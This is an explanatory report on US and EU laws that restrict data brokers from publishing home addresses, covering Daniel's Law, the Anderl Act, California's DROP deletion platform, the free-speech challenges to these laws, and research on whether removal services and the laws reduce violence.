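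Some of the lawful uses do not require a site that shows addresses to the public. A bank checking for fraud only needs to know whether the details match. A debt collector needs the address, but brokers, like AI developers, could limit such searches to customers they have checked. Journalism is harder to accommodate, because a government that decides who counts as a journalist could exclude its critics.

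### What the main laws require

| Law | Whom it protects | Main requirement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's Privacy Protection Act (US, 1994) | Drivers and vehicle owners | Licensing offices may release personal details only for listed purposes | In force |
| Daniel's Law (New Jersey, 2020) | Judges, prosecutors, police and relatives who live with them | Stop disclosing a home address after a request | In force, but facing a constitutional challenge |
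| Anderl Act (US, 2022) | Federal judges and close relatives | Brokers may not trade in their details | In force |
| Delete Act (California, 2023) | California residents | Registered brokers must act on a single deletion request | Deletions began in August |
| Consumer bureau's rule (US, proposed in 2024) | People in the US | More brokers would follow the rules for credit bureaus | Withdrawn in 2025 |
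| GDPR (EU, applied since 2018) | People in the EU | Companies need a legal basis and must handle objections and deletion requests | In force |

Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act after Rebecca Schaeffer's killer got her address from licence records. State offices may now release these records only for purposes such as court cases, insurance and vehicle recalls. Anyone who knowingly obtains or uses them for another purpose risks a criminal fine, and the driver can sue for at least $2,500.

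Licensed private investigators can still get the records under the Act, so critics say it would not have saved Schaeffer. But they can get them only for the purposes the Act lists, and the reason Robert Bardo gave is not among them. The agency would have had to lie or turn him away, though other public records might still have led him to her.

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act mainly restricts what government offices hand out. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in 2000, in a case about the powers of the states rather than free speech. Governments can usually close their own records more easily than they can stop a company from publishing information it already has.

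### Protection for judges and police

Most states now stop government offices from disclosing the home addresses of at least some public employees, according to The Columbian's *States shield addresses of judges, workers after threats*. Fewer states restrict private companies. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that more than a dozen states have laws similar to New Jersey's.

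Under Daniel's Law, a company has 10 days to stop disclosing a covered person's home address or unlisted phone number after that person sends it a notice, according to the law firm Klein Moynihan Turco. Lawfare reports that enforcement was weak until New Jersey strengthened the law in 2023. Covered people can now claim $1,000 per violation and transfer their claims to someone else. In the case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, nearly 20,000 officers have transferred theirs to a company called Atlas Data Privacy, which sends notices and sues. A broker that ignored 20,000 notices could owe $20 million, which gives it a much stronger incentive to comply than a complaint from one police officer would.

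The federal Anderl Act bars brokers from knowingly trading in the personal details of federal judges and their close relatives. Other businesses must take the details down within 72 hours of a written request, and a judge can ask a court to enforce the request. The Act does not cover state judges or legislators. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it exempts information that appears as part of a news story or commentary.

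### The free-speech challenge

The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally protects people who publish true information they obtained lawfully. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Few people doubt that protecting judges from murder is a compelling reason, so the dispute is mostly about whether these laws restrict too much.

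Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Privacy protection shouldn’t come at free speech’s expense* objects that Daniel's Law applies not only to brokers but to anyone who publishes an address after being asked not to. A company may also have to remove an address that anyone can still read in a public record. The New Jersey Attorney General (2025) defended the law, arguing that it mostly affects commercial speech, which gets less protection, and that American law has long protected privacy at home.

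New Jersey won the early rulings on its law protecting public officials' privacy. EPIC's *Judge Upholds New Jersey Law Protecting Public Officials’ Privacy and Security* reports that a federal trial judge called the brokers' constitutional objections "all without merit". First Amendment Watch describes a later case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that a reporter could not publish a police official's home address, even though the address was a matter of public concern. The reporter could still name the official's town, which was enough to show readers how far away the official lived.

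On 12 August 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that people seeking actual damages under Daniel's Law do not have to prove that a company acted knowingly or carelessly (Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement*, 2026). A broker that tried to comply but missed one misspelt record might therefore have to pay. First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought the ruling had probably doomed the law. The Third Circuit was still considering the challenge to the law in September, when it refused to pause evidence-gathering in the lawsuits (Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*).

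On 27 October, another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) explains that the trial court had faulted the law for requiring neither notice to the company nor proof that the company knew it was doing wrong. The law also had no exemption for news reporting, according to RCFP's *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026).

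The West Virginia decision does not settle the New Jersey case, because New Jersey requires notice before a company can be held liable. New Jersey could probably make its law easier to defend by also requiring proof of carelessness, which would protect companies that made an honest mistake but not those that ignored a notice.

### The exemption for public information

General privacy laws in the United States mostly avoid this dispute by exempting "publicly available information". Sherman found nearly identical exemptions in 12 state laws. The exemptions typically cover anything lawfully available from government records, and information that a company reasonably believes the person or the media have already made public.

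The argument for the exemption is that anyone can read a property deed at the county office, so preventing a company from repeating its contents restricts speech without making the deed secret. Sherman responds that copying, combining and selling the records online creates a danger that the paper deed does not. He would restrict those activities but still let anyone who asks the county office see the deed.

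His proposal would preserve public access to the records, but a court might overturn it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records for marketing, and treated the sale and use of such data as speech. A state would have to show that its law targets the danger of violence closely enough, which is difficult because nobody has measured how much violence the sales cause.

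### One deletion request for all of California

California's Delete Act lets a resident send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). DROP opened to the public in January 2026 and covers more than 600 brokers, according to *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency.

The platform sends brokers hashed details rather than a readable list of names. Hashing turns each detail into a code that is hard to reverse. The same detail always produces the same code, so a broker can hash its own records and look for matches. But even a small difference in the input produces a different code. If a resident gives only a new email address and the broker has only an old one, the codes will not match. CalPrivacy therefore advises people to supply more details, but someone hiding from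 an abuser may hesitate to give a government website so much information.

Brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August. They must check the platform at least every 45 days and then have 45 days to delete any matching data, so a request can take about 90 days, which is a long time for someone whose former partner is already looking for her. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* explains that if a broker acquires the person's data again, it must delete that data in the next cycle, which directly addresses the problem of listings that return.

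About 242,000 people had signed up for DROP by late February, according to White's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*. The total had passed 500,000 by 25 August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is quick growth, but it is only about 1.3% of California's 39 million residents.

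Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* puts the penalty for ignoring a deletion request at $200 per person per day, so a broker that ignored 1,000 people's requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Independent audits do not start until 2028. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* lists failure to register among the agency's main enforcement targets so far. In one such case, a Virginia-based broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late (Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*), which equals $200 a day for 182 days.

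The Delete Act has the same exemption for public information, which limits its value against violence. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* confirms that brokers may keep information that the government makes public, so a homeowner's address may stay online because it appears in a property record. Renters could benefit more, since brokers are more likely to have got their addresses from a shop or an app. The law may also remove phone numbers, movement data and estimates of income, which would make it harder for a robber to pick out rich people, but it does less to protect a homeowner from someone who already knows her name.

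Address confidentiality programmes offer survivors of abuse a different kind of protection. A state gives the survivor a substitute address for public records and forwards her post, so her real address never enters the records that brokers copy. Sherman points out gaps in these programmes. California's programme cannot delete information already in public records, and a survivor may have to sue a business that posts her address. Washington, D.C., expects applicants to have moved recently, to be about to move, or to have already kept their address hard to find.

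### Federal proposals and European law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits who can buy the reports that lenders and employers use. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the law to more brokers, including those that sell data about income or debts. The rule would also have restricted the sale of names and addresses that credit bureaus collect for their reports. A stalker has no permitted reason to buy such a report, so the rule would have closed off one source of current addresses. It would probably not have stopped a site from copying property records. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying it was not necessary or appropriate at the time.

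Proposals in Congress differ mainly in whom they would protect. The federal DELETE Act, first introduced in 2022, would create a national deletion system similar to California's. A 2023 proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz would have protected members of Congress, their families and their staff. Sherman reports that 54 civil society groups opposed it because it could have suppressed reporting on politicians. In September 2025, Senator Ron Wyden tried to pass a bill to protect everyone, but Cruz blocked it, arguing that the bill could make it harder to find out where sex offenders live. None of these proposals seems to have become law, and any bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

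In the European Union, the GDPR protects personal data even when it is already public. A company that copies addresses from a register needs a legal basis, must normally tell the people concerned within a month, and must consider objections and requests for deletion. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a company €240,000 over a database of contact details copied from LinkedIn, including details that people had chosen to show only to some users.

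European practice varies more than the law suggests. Swedish directory sites can get a publishing certificate that gives them much of the constitutional protection of a newspaper, so they still show home addresses. France is stricter about such sites but has had far more recorded attacks on cryptocurrency holders than the United States. The French suspects may have used leaked tax files or informants, which broker rules don't control, so the comparison doesn't show that privacy law fails.

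### Do removal services remove anything?

The best-known early test is a 2024 Consumer Reports study in which 32 volunteers tried seven removal services. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the services removed 35% of the profiles on average, while people who sent the requests themselves removed 70%. The Consumer Reports study had too few volunteers per service to rank the companies reliably.

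In a larger test, He and colleagues paid for 71 people in the United States to use one of four services for 30 days, and used a browser plugin to collect the status of each record. On average, the services reported success for 48.2% of a participant's records. Incogni had the highest rate, at 76.6%, and Kanary had the lowest, at 23.4%.

Even these figures may overstate the services' success. One of the four services, Optery, did not distinguish records it had removed from records it had never found, and the researchers counted both as successes. All of Optery's reported removals happened within 32 hours, with no change for the rest of the month, which would make sense if many of the records had never existed. The researchers also relied on the services' own reports, although one researcher subscribed to all four and confirmed that his or her own details were gone.

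Many of the records the services found may have described someone else. Twenty-five participants checked theirs and marked 41.1% as correct, 30.7% as incorrect and 28.2% as unclear. He et al. conclude that most of the records were not about the user, but this counts every unclear record as wrong. Among the records participants could judge, about 57% were correct. Still, a long list of successful removals may make a customer think she is safer than she is if some of the removed profiles belonged to a stranger with the same name.

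More than three quarters of the participants were students, who are less likely than older people to own property or appear in court records. The services might do worse for a judge with 30 years of public records. A month was also too short to show how many profiles return.

Using several services would cover more sites, since only 10 of 1,759 brokers appeared on all ten of the service lists that He and colleagues compared. But each service needs at least the customer's name, email address and city, and some require a full address, birth date and relatives' names. A breach would expose people who have a reason to hide. Customers also have to trust the owners, and the chief executive of one service, Onerep, turned out to have ties to people-search sites.

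The share of profiles removed is a poor measure of safety from someone who knows the victim's name, because one surviving profile may be enough. If her address is on $n$ sites and a service removes each listing with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that it removes them all is

$r^n.$

If a person is listed on 20 sites and a service has a 90% chance of removing each listing independently, the chance that it removes all of them is only 12%. On average, two listings would remain, and an offender who tries several sites will probably find one. But a robber who picks victims from a single broker's list won't find someone missing from that list unless he buys another. Partial removal could therefore protect someone from a robber choosing among strangers while doing little against a determined former partner.

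Removing listings can still be worth trying. It may slow down an impulsive offender, and it leaves less information for chatbots that draw on broker data. Manual requests did better than most services in the 2024 study and are free, though they take time. Someone in danger would learn more from having a trusted person try to find their address than from a company's list of successful removals.

### Has any of this reduced violence?

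No published study seems to have shown that a broker law or a removal service reduces violence. Public Service Alliance's *Your Address Is a Weapon* says that Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the U.S.* (2026) names protection against doxxing as one of the best-documented ways to reduce threats against officials. The Carnegie report mentions such protection under the heading "What we know works", but it only says that officials need it and cites no study that measured its effect. The Alliance offers removal services to public servants through its marketplace, so it has a reason to read the evidence favourably.

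There are also reasons to doubt that the laws have a large effect. Ciolli (2026) lists federal judges whom attackers killed at home in 1979 and 1988, long before people-search sites existed. Matthew Schafer (2024), a law professor, wrote in a memo on a proposed law to hide officials' addresses that he knew of no evidence that the perpetrators of the incidents he discussed had used public records. He added that the federal judges among the victims already had legal protection. These observations show that attackers have other ways to find a judge, but they don't show how many attacks the laws have prevented.

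Because states passed their laws at different times, researchers could compare incidents at the homes of protected officials, such as judges, with incidents at the homes of unprotected ones, such as councillors, before and after each law. States without a law would show how incidents changed in its absence. The main difficulty is that states often pass these laws after a terrible attack, when the number of attacks might have fallen anyway. Researchers should also count attacks on unprotected officials in the same state, in case offenders switch to them.

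A randomised trial would give a clearer answer about removal services. Researchers could offer a good service to half of a large group of officials immediately and to the other half six months later, and record threats and unwanted visits at home in both groups. Suppose 1% of officials have such an incident each year and removal halves the risk. The trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it counted only physical attacks, and these happened to one official in 10,000, it would need about 470,000 in each group.

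A trial measuring threats and visits is therefore feasible, but one measuring physical attacks is not. Even the smaller trial would need to check whether the addresses had become harder to find. If they had not, finding no effect would show only that the service had failed to hide them, not that hiding addresses is useless.

### What broker laws cannot reach

Many brokers do not register. He and colleagues found that 71.7% of the brokers on removal services' lists were missing from the registers of all four states they checked. Some may fall outside the states' legal definitions of a data broker, but others may be ignoring the law. Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion* reports that Senator Wyden asked state regulators in 2026 to act against companies that selectively ignore people's requests.

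Foreign sites are harder to control. In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined a website €525,000 for publishing people's addresses and phone numbers without having an EU representative to receive deletion requests. A regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or money in Europe, and the addresses can stay online in the meantime. Search engines can make the site harder to find by removing links to it, but anyone who knows the web address can still visit it.

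Criminals who sell stolen databases do not register as brokers or answer deletion requests. Broker laws could still reduce what thieves can steal by making legal companies hold less data. They could also raise the price of a current address, since a thief with an old file may need a broker to update it.

Deletion also does not remove copies that a broker has already sold. A marketing company, an investigator or a stalker may have kept one, and a long-term resident's address in it will probably still be correct. People who have just moved can benefit much more because older copies do not contain their new address, but they need protection before they register to vote, buy the house or order a parcel.
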